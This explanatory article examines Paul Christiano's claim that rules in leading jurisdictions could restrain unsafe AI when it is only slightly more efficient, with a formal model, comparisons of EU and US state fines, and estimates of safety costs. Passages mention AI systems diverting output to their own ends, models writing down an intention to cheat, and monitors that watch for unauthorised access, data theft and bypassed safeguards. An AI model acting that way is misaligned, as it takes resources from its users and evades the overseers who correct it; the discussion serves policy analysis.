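# Whether leading jurisdictions can constrain risky AI development when unsafe AI is only slightly more efficient

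## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

In 2015 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that the need for a worldwide agreement to restrain dangerous AI development depends on how much developers gain by building AI unsafely. He thought that if the gain is modest, rules in the places best suited to AI development could be enough. Many people hold that only a worldwide agreement could work, because most laws apply only within the territory of the government that makes them. If one country forbids a dangerous way of building AI, developers may move to another.

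The claim is one sentence in a longer essay, *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, on the website Arbital. Christiano was mainly asking how good a technical fix AI researchers should aim for, and he mentioned jurisdictions (territories that can make and enforce their own rules, such as a country, a US state or the European Union) in passing. He often paired safety with efficiency in his work of that period. *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* (2016), for example, was about designing "safe, efficient AI systems".

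Christiano has since held several posts that let him influence AI policy. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, he led the company's alignment research from 2017 to 2021. It also says he founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Axios reported in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) that the foundation appointed him to its board in September 2026.

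### Technical and social solutions

The essay is about the AI control problem, now usually called the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to act as its users want. Christiano divides solutions into technical and social ones. A technical solution is a way of building AI that is both safe and as efficient as any alternative. Developers who have one lose nothing by choosing safe AI, so it hardly matters how badly society coordinates. A social solution stops people from using unsafe AI even though it is cheaper or more effective.

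Christiano thinks the world needs some technical progress and some coordination, but that strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. The two are linked by the efficiency gap, which is how much more output per unit of cost unsafe AI gives than the best safe AI that does the same task. Technical progress narrows this gap. When the gap is narrow, people have less reason to break the rules, a few breaches do less harm, and society has longer to respond, so even weak coordination may be enough. A society that could keep all resources out of unsafe AI would be secure however wide the gap was.

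"Social" is a broad category here. Researchers might agree among themselves to develop and share safe AI first. Governments might jointly restrict unsafe AI, or seize the resources that it and its human sympathisers control. A single cautious project might also get so far ahead of its rivals that it could run safe, inefficient AI until something better came along. Christiano is sceptical of most of these, especially the draconian ones, but he expects some informal coordination. Engineers tend to be happier on projects that they think do good, which he expects to make unsafe projects slightly harder and safe tools slightly better. He expects this to make up for small efficiency gaps, but is unsure about large ones.

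Later writers make much the same division under other names. Many call the extra cost of safety the "alignment tax" or "safety tax", and according to the EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, Christiano distinguishes between finding ways to pay the tax and finding ways to reduce it. Joe Carlsmith, an essayist on AI risk who works at the AI company Anthropic, separates "safety progress", the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely, from "capability restraint", which means holding back until that ability exists. His division matches Christiano's only loosely, because Carlsmith is mostly concerned with whether developers wait for safety research to catch up, while Christiano imagines safe and unsafe systems available at the same time at different prices and asks how many people will pay the higher price.

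### Efficiency and safety as numbers

Christiano calls a system efficient if it is as cheap and effective at its tasks as any other system that people could build with the technology available at the time. He measures efficiency by comparing a system's cost with the cost of the most efficient system that can do the same job. If the cheapest system that can review a contract is unsafe and charges $90, and the best safe system charges $100, the safe system is 90% efficient. A dollar spent on the unsafe system buys about 11% more, but Christiano treats 90% efficiency as a "10% gap", and the difference is unimportant at this size. A system with 10% efficiency costs ten times as much as its unsafe rival, which is what he means by a 10x gap.

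Human supervision lowers efficiency, and lowers it more as computing gets cheaper. If the $100 review consists of $90 of computing and $10 of a lawyer's checking, and the computing later falls to $9, the lawyer's $10 more than doubles the bill and efficiency drops from 90% to 47%. Christiano concludes that in the long run an efficient system can use only negligible human labour. A modest gap today may therefore widen even if the safety method never changes.

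Christiano calls an AI system safe if it applies its efforts as its users would want and leaves them in control of what it gains. He measures safety as the expected fraction of the system's output that the user captures. An AI that runs an online shop, earns $1,000 and diverts $50 to its own ends has a safety of 95%. So does an AI with a 95% chance of handing over everything and a 5% chance of handing over nothing. Christiano notes that many futurists expect real systems to be either almost wholly safe or almost wholly unsafe. In that case, as in the second example, an intermediate value reflects uncertainty about which kind of system one has.

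He combines the two measures in a simple model. A system's output is proportional to its efficiency, and part of that output goes to the user while the rest goes to the system's other goals. An example shows why the size of the efficiency gap matters. With the same budget, an unsafe system produces 100 units and a safe one, 90% as efficient, produces 90. If the unsafe system is 95% safe, its user keeps 95 units, 5 more than the safe system would provide. A rule that takes slightly more than 5 units from the unsafe project would therefore change the decision. If the safe system were only a tenth as efficient, it would produce 10 units, and the rule would have to take more than 85 of the user's 95 units. Even if the unsafe system diverted 85% of its output, its user would keep 15 units, still more than the safe system would provide.

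Christiano calls these measures crude and warns against conclusions that depend heavily on the model. He compares the situation to an employer getting more work from an agent by giving up a larger share of the profit, but says this comparison also deserves only limited trust.

### Who would choose an unsafe system?

When no system is both fully safe and fully efficient, users have to trade one against the other. Christiano gives three reasons why some would choose the unsafe side:

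- They want the highest return for themselves, and will accept some loss of safety to get it.
- They share the aims that the unsafe system pursues, or they value the spread of intelligence or complexity for its own sake.
- They are trading with someone who shares those aims and who is willing to subsidise the system.

Small penalties deter only people who want the highest return. Someone who wants the unsafe system's aims to prevail may willingly pay extra for it, and a sponsor can raise a subsidy to offset whatever a rule costs. To stop such people, a government needs an outright ban that it can enforce. Otherwise, it has to hope that they are few and have little money. Christiano does not estimate how many there might be.

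### The claim about jurisdictions

Christiano would be surprised if international coordination were strong enough to block unsafe AI that was many times more efficient than safe AI, and he points to nuclear disarmament as a comparison. If unsafe AI were only modestly more efficient, he writes, blocking it would not necessarily take international coordination, "just action by the most efficient jurisdictions". Regulation, he adds, would only need to make unsafe projects very slightly harder.

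He doesn't define "most efficient jurisdictions" or spell out the reasoning. The natural reading is that these are places where developing AI costs less, or yields more, than almost anywhere else. Such a jurisdiction's location advantage is how much more output per unit of cost a project gets there than in the best alternative without the rule in question. A developer who leaves to escape the rule gives up that advantage, so obeying is the better choice if the advantage is worth more than the efficiency gap between safe and unsafe AI.

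The rules could work even if some people broke them. Christiano is concerned about the share of the world's resources that ends up serving aims no human user chose, and a small share that grows slowly may be tolerable. *Machines of Faithful Obedience* similarly claims that the world can cope with some bad AIs as long as the vast majority of the computing power that runs AI goes to faithful ones. Imperfect rules would not be enough if unsafe AI were ten times as efficient, because even a very small unsafe investment would soon outgrow everything around it.

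Christiano considers only two sizes of efficiency gap between safe and unsafe AI. He sees a good chance that society can handle a 10% gap and thinks it pretty unlikely that it can handle a 10x gap. He offers no data or derivation for these judgements, and he doesn't say whether society could handle gaps in between, such as 50% or twofold. Both judgements cover all social solutions together, including informal cooperation among researchers, so they don't imply that rules in leading jurisdictions could handle a 10% gap on their own.

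Christiano used the figures to set research priorities. He thinks raising safe AI from 10% efficiency to 90% is worth more than raising it from 1% to 10%, because society probably cannot handle the gap at 10% but probably can at 90%. Going from 90% to 100% matters less. A postscript gives one exception. If AI went from obscurity to radically superhuman ability within days or weeks, the first developer might take over the world before anyone caught up. A safe system with a tenth of the efficiency might then be enough, since it would need ten weeks instead of one. He thinks this scenario is unlikely. It would leave ordinary regulation hardly any time to operate.

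A year later, Christiano (2016) wrote in *Handling destructive technology* that solving AI control is only "delaying the inevitable" with respect to the need for global coordination, though he still thought the work valuable. His roundup *My recent posts* describes that essay as explaining the upside of AI control in a universe where people eventually need to build a "singleton", a single authority at the top of the world order. Together with the earlier essay, it suggests that rules in leading jurisdictions could get the world through the arrival of AI without a treaty, but that the world may still need one later for AI or for some other technology.

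Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, is more guarded on this question. He is comparatively optimistic about domestic regulation, though still fairly pessimistic in absolute terms, and he thinks domestic restraint can achieve only a limited amount when another nation is less restrained. Christiano could accept that and still answer that the less restrained nation gains little when unsafe AI is only slightly more efficient. They would then disagree mainly about the size of that efficiency gap.

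### What a jurisdiction can regulate

"Action" could mean rules on developing AI within a jurisdiction, selling AI in its market, or supplying inputs to developers elsewhere.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, partly regulates development. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety protocols, and it applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. It therefore also covers models trained elsewhere but deployed or operating in New York. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the act covers a model only if it is at least partly in New York, and that this limit, which California's law lacks, may help the act survive a challenge under the constitutional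 doctrine protecting trade between states.

A market-access rule applies to whatever a company sells in a territory, wherever the company made it. The EU AI Act's *Article 2* covers providers that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, even if they are based elsewhere, and some foreign systems whose output people use in the EU. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, apart from tests in real-world conditions. The act therefore does not cover a laboratory in Paris that trains a dangerous model but neither sells it nor puts it to use. Article 2 also exempts systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes.

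Rules on inputs mostly concern compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that US export controls on chips already limit China's access to compute. Carlsmith sees compute as a source of leverage because advanced AI needs large amounts of it from a very specific supply chain.

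Christiano's phrase best fits rules on development, since a place is "efficient" for the people who work there. These are also the rules a project can most easily escape by moving. A market-access rule applies wherever the product was developed, so a company can escape it only by giving up the customers in that market. An export control affects developers outside the country. A jurisdiction with a large market or control over the chip supply may therefore be able to restrain projects that its location advantage alone would not keep there.

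### What has to be true

The claim, as Christiano put it, holds only if the efficiency gap between safe and unsafe AI is small, and the leading jurisdictions' location advantage exceeds that gap and regulatory friction combined. Regulatory friction is the part of a rule's burden that does not improve safety, such as duplicated paperwork or waiting for a decision.

Projects also have to stay in the leading jurisdictions. A location advantage is little use if companies are quick to leave anyway, or if they practise regulatory arbitrage, which means moving an activity, or restructuring it on paper, to come under looser rules. Rival jurisdictions must also not undercut the leaders with subsidies or laxer laws. If they do, the leaders may loosen their own rules to keep projects, leading to a race to the bottom.

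Finally, the leading jurisdictions must be both willing and able to act. A US state may want strict rules but lose them to preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act shortly after President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. EU member states are in a similar position, since EU law takes precedence over national law in the fields it covers. The US and Chinese governments have no such authority above them, but they may prefer the most productive AI industry to the safest one.

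## When would rules in the leading places be enough?

Christiano stated his claim about jurisdictions in words, and this reference formalises it as the inequality below. The inequality compares what a developer gets by obeying a safety rule in a leading jurisdiction with what it would get by leaving to build unsafe AI elsewhere.

### The condition for staying

Take a developer with a fixed budget. Suppose that, if the rule caused no friction, this budget would buy 1 unit of output from a safe system in the leading jurisdiction. Four quantities then decide whether the developer stays:

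- **g** is the efficiency gap between unsafe and safe AI.
- **a** is the leading jurisdiction's location advantage.
- **r** is regulatory friction, as a share of the project's other costs.
- **m** is the cost of moving, as a share of the project's costs over its whole life.

Friction raises the cost of each unit of output, so a safe project at home yields 1/(1 + r). An unsafe project at home would yield 1 + g. If the developer takes it abroad, the loss of the location advantage divides that output by 1 + a, and the cost of the move divides it by 1 + m. The unsafe project abroad therefore yields (1 + g)/((1 + a)(1 + m)). Staying safe at home gives the higher yield when

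(1 + g)(1 + r) < (1 + a)(1 + m)

The left side is what the developer gains by leaving, and the right side is what it loses. When all four quantities are small, the condition is roughly g + r < a + m.

Suppose the gap is 10%, friction is 2% and moving is free. The left side is then 1.10 × 1.02 = 1.122. If the location advantage is 5%, the right side is 1.05 and the condition fails. The safe project yields 0.98 and the unsafe one abroad yields 1.05, so the developer does better by moving. If the location advantage is 20%, the unsafe project abroad yields 0.92, and the developer does better by staying and following the rules. The break-even location advantage is 12.2%.

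Friction matters most when the location advantage is only slightly larger than the efficiency gap. A location advantage of 11% can keep a project in place despite a 10% gap, but only while friction stays below about 0.9%. Each point of friction offsets about a point of location advantage without improving safety, so a government that wants strict standards has good reason to cut paperwork and waiting times.

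Moving costs mainly deter existing projects from leaving. If relocating a $1 billion project costs $70 million, m is 7%, which is just enough to reverse the result in the 5% example. A developer still choosing a site has nothing to relocate, so m is close to zero for new projects. For larger projects, m is also smaller. If moving a $10 billion project still costs $70 million, m is 0.7%.

The inequality assumes that the developer values everything the unsafe system produces. If the system diverts 5% to its own ends, the developer keeps 1.045 of the 1.10 units, and a location advantage of 6.6% is enough. But a developer who doesn't expect the diversion will act as if it were zero, so 12.2% is the safer figure for government planning.

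If the gap is tenfold, the left side becomes 10.2, so a leading jurisdiction would have to be more than ten times as productive as the best alternative.

### How many places must act

The location advantage depends on which places have adopted the rule, because each one that does so is no longer an escape route. Imagine five places where the same project costs 0%, 3%, 6%, 15% and 30% more than in the cheapest. If only the cheapest has the rule, a developer can escape it for 3%. If the three cheapest have it, escape costs 15%. With 2% friction and free movement, the rule can withstand these gaps:

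| Places with the rule | Extra cost in the best place without it | Largest efficiency gap the rule can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest only | 3% | 1.0% |
| Cheapest two | 6% | 3.9% |
| Cheapest three | 15% | 12.7% |
| Cheapest four | 30% | 27.5% |

With a 10% gap, the first three places must all have the rule. With a tenfold gap, all five must, because an unsafe project in the most expensive place would still produce almost eight times as much as a safe one in the cheapest. A sixth place without the rule would make it ineffective unless that place's costs were more than ten times those of the cheapest.

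Three places are enough in this example only because costs jump between the third and the fourth. If the fourth were just 8% more expensive than the cheapest, it would have to join too. A government judging whether its group is large enough should therefore look at how much worse the best place outside the group is than the best place inside it.

The rule constrains developers only if they can use the cheapest place, and some can't, perhaps because of visa rules or limits on foreign investment. For a project confined to the third place and those below it, moving to the fourth raises costs by only about 8.5%, less than the 12.2% needed to deter the move. That developer would go to the fourth place and build unsafe AI there.

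Places can end up with similar rules without a treaty. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state bills with the EU's rules and attributes the resemblance to the many experts, companies and campaign groups that took part in drafting both. It also finds that the measures that became law were modest and mirrored what companies already did, while the most demanding proposals failed. This is encouraging evidence that places can act in parallel, but only on rules that impose little burden on developers.

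### Deterring developers who stay

A developer can also stay and break the rule in secret. It then keeps the location advantage, so that advantage doesn't help the government enforce the rule. The government can deter secret violations only if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain from breaking the rule.

With a 10% gap, an unsafe $1 billion project gains $100 million over a safe one. To deter it, the penalty has to be more than $500 million if the authorities would catch it one time in five, or more than $2 billion if they would catch it one time in twenty. A developer who also evades the 2% friction gains about $120 million, which raises the $500 million figure to about $600 million. "Penalty" here covers everything the developer loses by being caught, including fines, sales and reputation.

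Penalties work as intended only if the location advantage is large enough. In the 5% example, an undetected unsafe project at home produces about $52 million more than the same project abroad, so the developer leaves once the expected penalty exceeds that amount. In the 20% example, leaving is worse than complying, so a large enough penalty makes the developer comply. Heavy fines don't drive away developers who intend to comply, but friction might, because compliant developers also have to bear it.

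### How large are the current fines?

Of the laws that apply or will soon apply to the most advanced AI developers, only the EU's allows fines on anything like this scale. The European Commission's *Article 101*, the AI Act's provision on fines for general-purpose models, lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained this power on 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). RANE's *Brussels to Gain Enforcement Powers Over Most Capable AI Models* (2026) puts €15 million at $17 million.

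California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, caps penalties at $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. New York's RAISE Act will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that Illinois has chosen the same amounts as New York and that both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

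For a company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion and a one-in-five chance of detection, the maximum fines compare as follows with a gain of $100 million:

| Law | Maximum fine | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $600 million | $120 million |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $0.2 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $0.2 million, then $0.6 million |

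The EU's maximum fine is enough in this example, though not by much. At a one-in-five chance of detection, the expected fine is at most 0.6% of turnover, which outweighs a 10% gain only if the unsafe project costs less than 6% of turnover. A developer that spends a large share of its turnover on one model could still profit after paying the maximum. The Commission must also keep fines proportionate and show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, so actual fines may be well below the maximum.

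The state fines are far too small to deter alone. To reach $500 million, California would have to prove 500 violations and New York 168. Legislators considered higher fines. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 records a cut in the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes a cut from $10 million and $30 million to the present amounts. Even the original fines would have been small compared with a gain of $100 million.

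California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have tied penalties to the size of the project. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* puts the bill's maximum penalties at 10% of the cost of compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a $1 billion project that spends everything on compute, the maximums would be $100 million and $300 million. These penalties would still be too small to deter violations at a one-in-five chance of detection, but unlike a flat fine, they would grow with the project.

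The state laws also leave a gap for young companies. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "large frontier developer" partly by annual revenue of more than $500 million, counting affiliates, and its penalty clause applies only to these developers. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but few sales would have some duties under the act, such as reporting serious incidents, but would not face these fines. In the EU, a company with little turnover can still be fined up to €15 million.

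*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design and disclose their own risk management, and public bodies check what they claim. Like the other state laws, SB 53 isn't mainly meant to make unsafe AI unprofitable. A large developer breaks the law if it fails to publish a required document, makes a misleading statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own safety framework. But the developer writes that framework and chooses the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, so it could comply fully and still build a system that Christiano would call unsafe.

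### Detection and penalties other than fines

The chance of detection matters as much as the size of the penalty, since doubling either doubles the expected penalty. The EU has strong inspection powers. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can demand access to a model's source code and its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. It can ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would reveal what the inspectors looked at, which makes it harder for a company to behave well only where it knows someone is looking.

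Inspectors also need time and expertise. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Pour Demain, a think tank cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found that the office's planned staff and budget look inadequate, and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

State enforcement depends heavily on information from companies and their employees. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but CSIS notes that New York's legislators removed similar protections from the RAISE Act. They also removed a requirement for outside evaluation. Illinois kept its own, and its third-party audits start in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins. An auditor with access to a company's records could considerably raise the chance of detection, but even certain detection would not make a $1 million fine outweigh a $100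 million gain.

The strongest penalty under these laws may be exclusion from the EU market. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* lists the power to make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though the AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage. A company that expects $1 billion in EU sales from a model has more to lose from a ban than from the $600 million fine in the table.

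### A similar model from tax competition

Economists have studied a condition closely related to the condition for staying in their research on whether countries can tax companies that are free to leave. The simplest theory predicts that governments will undercut one another until taxes are too low. In *Agglomeration, Integration and Tax Harmonization* (2002; journal version 2004), Baldwin and Krugman show that the result can be different when firms benefit from being near one another.

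The model has two countries, north and south, with the same technology and tastes. Workers stay where they are, but entrepreneurs, who each run one manufacturing firm, can move. Shipping manufactured goods between the countries is costly, so they are cheaper where firms gather. The entrepreneurs' spending there also enlarges the local market. Both effects attract more firms, and when trade is open enough, all manufacturing ends up in one country. The model starts with all of it in the north.

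An entrepreneur who left the north alone would give up these benefits. Baldwin and Krugman call their value the agglomeration rent and write it as Ω, the ratio of an entrepreneur's real pre-tax income in the north to what the same person would earn in the south. With tax rates of t in the north and t* in the south, firms stay as long as

(1 − t)Ω ≥ 1 − t*

Ω plays the same role here as 1 + a in the condition for AI. If Ω is 1.2 and the south taxes at 20%, the north can tax at up to 33% before anyone leaves.

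In practice the north has less freedom than this, because the south might cut its rate to win the whole cluster. Suppose the south normally prefers a rate of 20% but would accept 10% if that brought it all of manufacturing. The north then has to keep its rate down to 25%. At that rate the south gains nothing by trying to win the cluster, so it goes back to 20%. Baldwin and Krugman compare the north to a monopolist that keeps its price just low enough to deter a new competitor.

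A leading AI jurisdiction therefore has to consider what its rivals could offer as well as what they offer now. In the example with a 20% location advantage, a subsidy that raised output abroad by 7% would be enough to make moving there worthwhile. The threat of such competition alone limits how strict the leader can be, though how far rivals would go in practice is a separate question.

Going over the limit could drive out the whole industry, and lowering the tax again may not bring it back, because when firms cluster, each one that leaves makes the place less attractive to the rest. In simpler models, a slightly higher tax drives out only slightly more capital. A government that isn't sure of its location advantage should therefore stay well below its estimate of the limit. The limit also assumes that firms leave one at a time. If several large AI companies moved together, they could take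 much of the cluster with them and would give up less than Ω implies.

Baldwin and Krugman found some support for their model in European data from 1965 to 2000. Corporate tax revenue, as a share of GDP, was consistently higher in Germany, France, Italy and the Benelux countries than in Spain, Portugal, Ireland and Greece. The gap widened until the mid-1980s, even as trade became freer, and later narrowed mostly because the poorer countries' figures rose. They admit the measure is crude. A more sophisticated one, an average for 16 countries, rose until the late 1980s and then fell. The data count against a simple race to the bottom over those years, but they don't show that clustering was the reason. Other theorists have also concluded that clustering weakens tax competition, and Forslid, in *Tax Competition and Agglomeration*, calls this a recurrent finding.

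In the model, agreeing on a common tax rate halfway between the two countries' rates would leave both governments worse off. A minimum rate just below the south's usual 20% would leave the south no worse off, and it would let the north raise its rate to about 33% because the south could no longer cut its own to 10%. By the same reasoning, a modest international minimum standard for AI safety might let the leading places be much stricter without anyone else having to adopt their rules.

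### Where regulation differs from a tax

A government can spend tax revenue on its own residents, which is why the north in Baldwin and Krugman's model taxes as much as it can without losing its industry. The benefits of AI safety go mostly to people in other countries, so a government may stop well short of the strictest rule its location advantage would support.

Losing a few firms can also be worse for a safety regulator than for a tax authority, which loses only a little revenue. The firms that leave may be the ones that most needed supervision, and they might go on to build the systems the rule was meant to prevent.

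Companies can usually calculate a tax in advance, but the cost of a safety rule depends on how officials interpret it and how quickly they decide. A company might leave because it fears a long delay, even if the average delay is short. But a safety rule, unlike a tax on profits, gives companies an incentive to find cheaper ways to be safe, which can narrow the efficiency gap for everyone who adopts them.

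The advantages that keep AI companies where they are may also differ from those in the model. In the model, the agglomeration rent is largest when trade costs are moderate and disappears when trade is completely free, because firms can then serve every market equally well from anywhere. Companies can deliver AI over the internet at almost no cost, so being near customers may matter little. A location advantage in AI would have to come mainly from factors such as skilled staff, investors, chips and electricity.

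### What the condition leaves open

Even when the condition holds, unsafe projects are uncompetitive but still possible. With a 20% location advantage, an unsafe project abroad produces only 6.5% less than a safe one at home. On a $1 billion project, a sponsor who shares the unsafe system's aims could make up the difference with about $70 million. So could a government that wants an AI programme on its own territory for military reasons or prestige. A competitive disadvantage doesn't constrain actors who are indifferent to profit, and neither do fines they can afford.

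How much this matters depends on the danger. An uncompetitive project is unlikely to gain the large share of the world's resources that worried Christiano, as long as few people are willing to subsidise it. SB 53 covers another kind of harm, defining a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, for example through help with a biological weapon. An unprofitable project can still cause such an incident.

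## How much efficiency does safe development give up?

No one has measured the efficiency gap between safe and unsafe AI as a single number. That would require comparing two systems built for the same job, one with every useful safety measure and one with none. Existing estimates cover particular measures, and range from about 1% of training costs for testing and disclosure to about 20% more computing for monitoring some of the most capable models. The loss from delays is harder to estimate and may be larger than either.

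A safety measure widens the efficiency gap between safe and unsafe development only if a developer indifferent to safety would skip it. In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, published on Strange Loop Canon, the blogger Rohit Krishnan argues that much AI safety work is ordinary engineering, because a product has to do what its users ask. Companies also have commercial reasons to guard their models' weights, which are worth billions of dollars. Such work costs money but hardly widens the gap.

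### Testing and disclosure

In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of complying with laws like California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. He put the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models, at $5 million and $15 million. Companies pay higher salaries, so he assumed that a developer would spend $25 million to do similar work itself. He expected the training run for OpenAI's GPT-6, then unreleased, to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion. Testing would add 0.1% to the lower figure and about 0.03% to the higher one.

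People who work at AI companies told Alexander that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay. They suggested an overall figure ten times higher, or 1% of training costs. He added perhaps another 1% for third-party audits and a way to verify where chips are, which he expects safety campaigners to ask for next.

These numbers are rough, because the budgets are Alexander's own estimates and the tenfold increase is based on informal conversations. He says he could be wrong by a factor of ten. If the true cost were ten times higher, testing and disclosure alone would reach the 10% that Christiano thought society could probably handle. The $25 million is also close to a fixed cost, so it takes a larger share of a smaller project's budget. It would be 2.5% of a $1 billion training run, not counting complexity and delay.

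Part of Alexander's 1% to 2% is regulatory friction. This doesn't matter to a developer deciding whether to leave, because friction and the efficiency gap have the same weight in the condition for staying.

### Krishnan's objection

Krishnan replied that Alexander's calculation works only if a company can keep its safety work separate from everything else, which he thinks no organisation can do. He describes a "coordination friction" in which staff have to wait for one another and the whole company tries out new ideas more slowly. His example is Facebook's legal department, which he puts at about 2,000 of 80,000 employees, or 2.5%. He believes it holds the business back by far more than that, but presumably prevents enough trouble to be worth it.

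Alexander replied in the comments on Strange Loop Canon that his estimate already included friction. He had put the direct cost of testing at 0.1% and multiplied it by ten to account for complexity, staff and delay, so adding more for friction would count it twice. Krishnan accepted 1% to 2% as a reasonable insider's view of the extra cost, but wrote that Alexander was treating friction as a tax, while Krishnan saw it as a limit on how fast a company can move.

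Neither of them has measured the slowdown. The Facebook example shows that a small department can plausibly have a large effect, but Krishnan gives no figure for it, and a legal department handles much besides safety. Alexander's low estimate looks more plausible for the rules he was considering. One reader pointed out that the leading companies already did almost everything on his list voluntarily, which fits CSIS's finding that the measures that became law mirrored existing practice. A law that requires what a company already does can't slow it down much. Krishnan's objection is stronger against stricter rules, such as requiring approval before each training run.

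Krishnan also suspects that compliance work puts off talented young researchers. The same reader, who knows many researchers, replied that most of them want to build advanced AI responsibly and that many had moved to Anthropic from its rivals. Christiano, too, expected engineers to prefer safe projects.

### Safeguards on running models

Some safety measures use extra computing every time a model runs. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, for example, are AI models that check conversations with the main model and block jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past its safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they add 23.7% to the computing the main model needs. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the share refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

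The overhead fell sharply within a year. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a newer system in which a lightweight first check screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a classifier that needs more computing. The whole system needs 3.5% as much computing as the generation before it. If that earlier generation needed as much as the 2025 classifiers, the new system adds less than 1% to the computing needed to run the model. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it refused 0.05% of queries, and some of those refusals were presumably correct. It was also harder to defeat than the other versions the researchers tested. This is the kind of technical progress that Christiano hoped would narrow the gap.

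But these classifiers mainly stop people from misusing a model. Christiano was worried about models that pursue their own goals, and OpenAI's monitoring comes closer to addressing that problem. Its classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, that the model produces. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to bypass safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds 20% to the computing it covers, though the figure varies between workloads.

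By Christiano's measure, a system that needs 20% more computing to do the same work is about 83% efficient. This figure applies only to the monitored work, which includes training and testing where capable models use tools. If monitored work made up half of a developer's costs, total costs would rise by 10%.

Automated monitoring, unlike human supervision, gets cheaper as computing does. But people still have to judge the serious alerts. OpenAI expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

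Monitoring also works better when a model writes out its reasoning in a form people can follow. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which is easier to catch than one that leaves this out. To keep reasoning readable, a developer might have to give up some training methods and so lose some capability. No laboratory seems to have published a figure for this loss.

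The academic evidence is thin. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) compares how well models perform with how much their written reasoning reveals, and finds a weak link that changes direction between models and subjects. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, better performance went with less revealing reasoning in mathematics and more revealing reasoning in code. Training on instruction-following tasks made reasoning highly revealing, but one model lost a lot of performance. That model has only 1.5 billion parameters, so the result shows that making reasoning more revealing can reduce performance, but not how large the reduction would be in a leading system.

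### Delays at Anthropic and OpenAI

Delaying training may be the safety measure that has sacrificed the most efficiency so far. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of building a model. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces the explanation from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei wrote that the company wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

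The delay may set Anthropic back by less than six weeks, because its smaller-scale research continues. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports Amodei's view that this research will make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time. Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety, security and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees.

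Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that outsiders can't check the dates because Anthropic is the only source for both the original schedule and the delay. The post still accepts that the company postponed something, because its share prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The prospectus also warned that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors. The post also reports an earlier, longer delay, in which Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei later said the company had probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months as a result.

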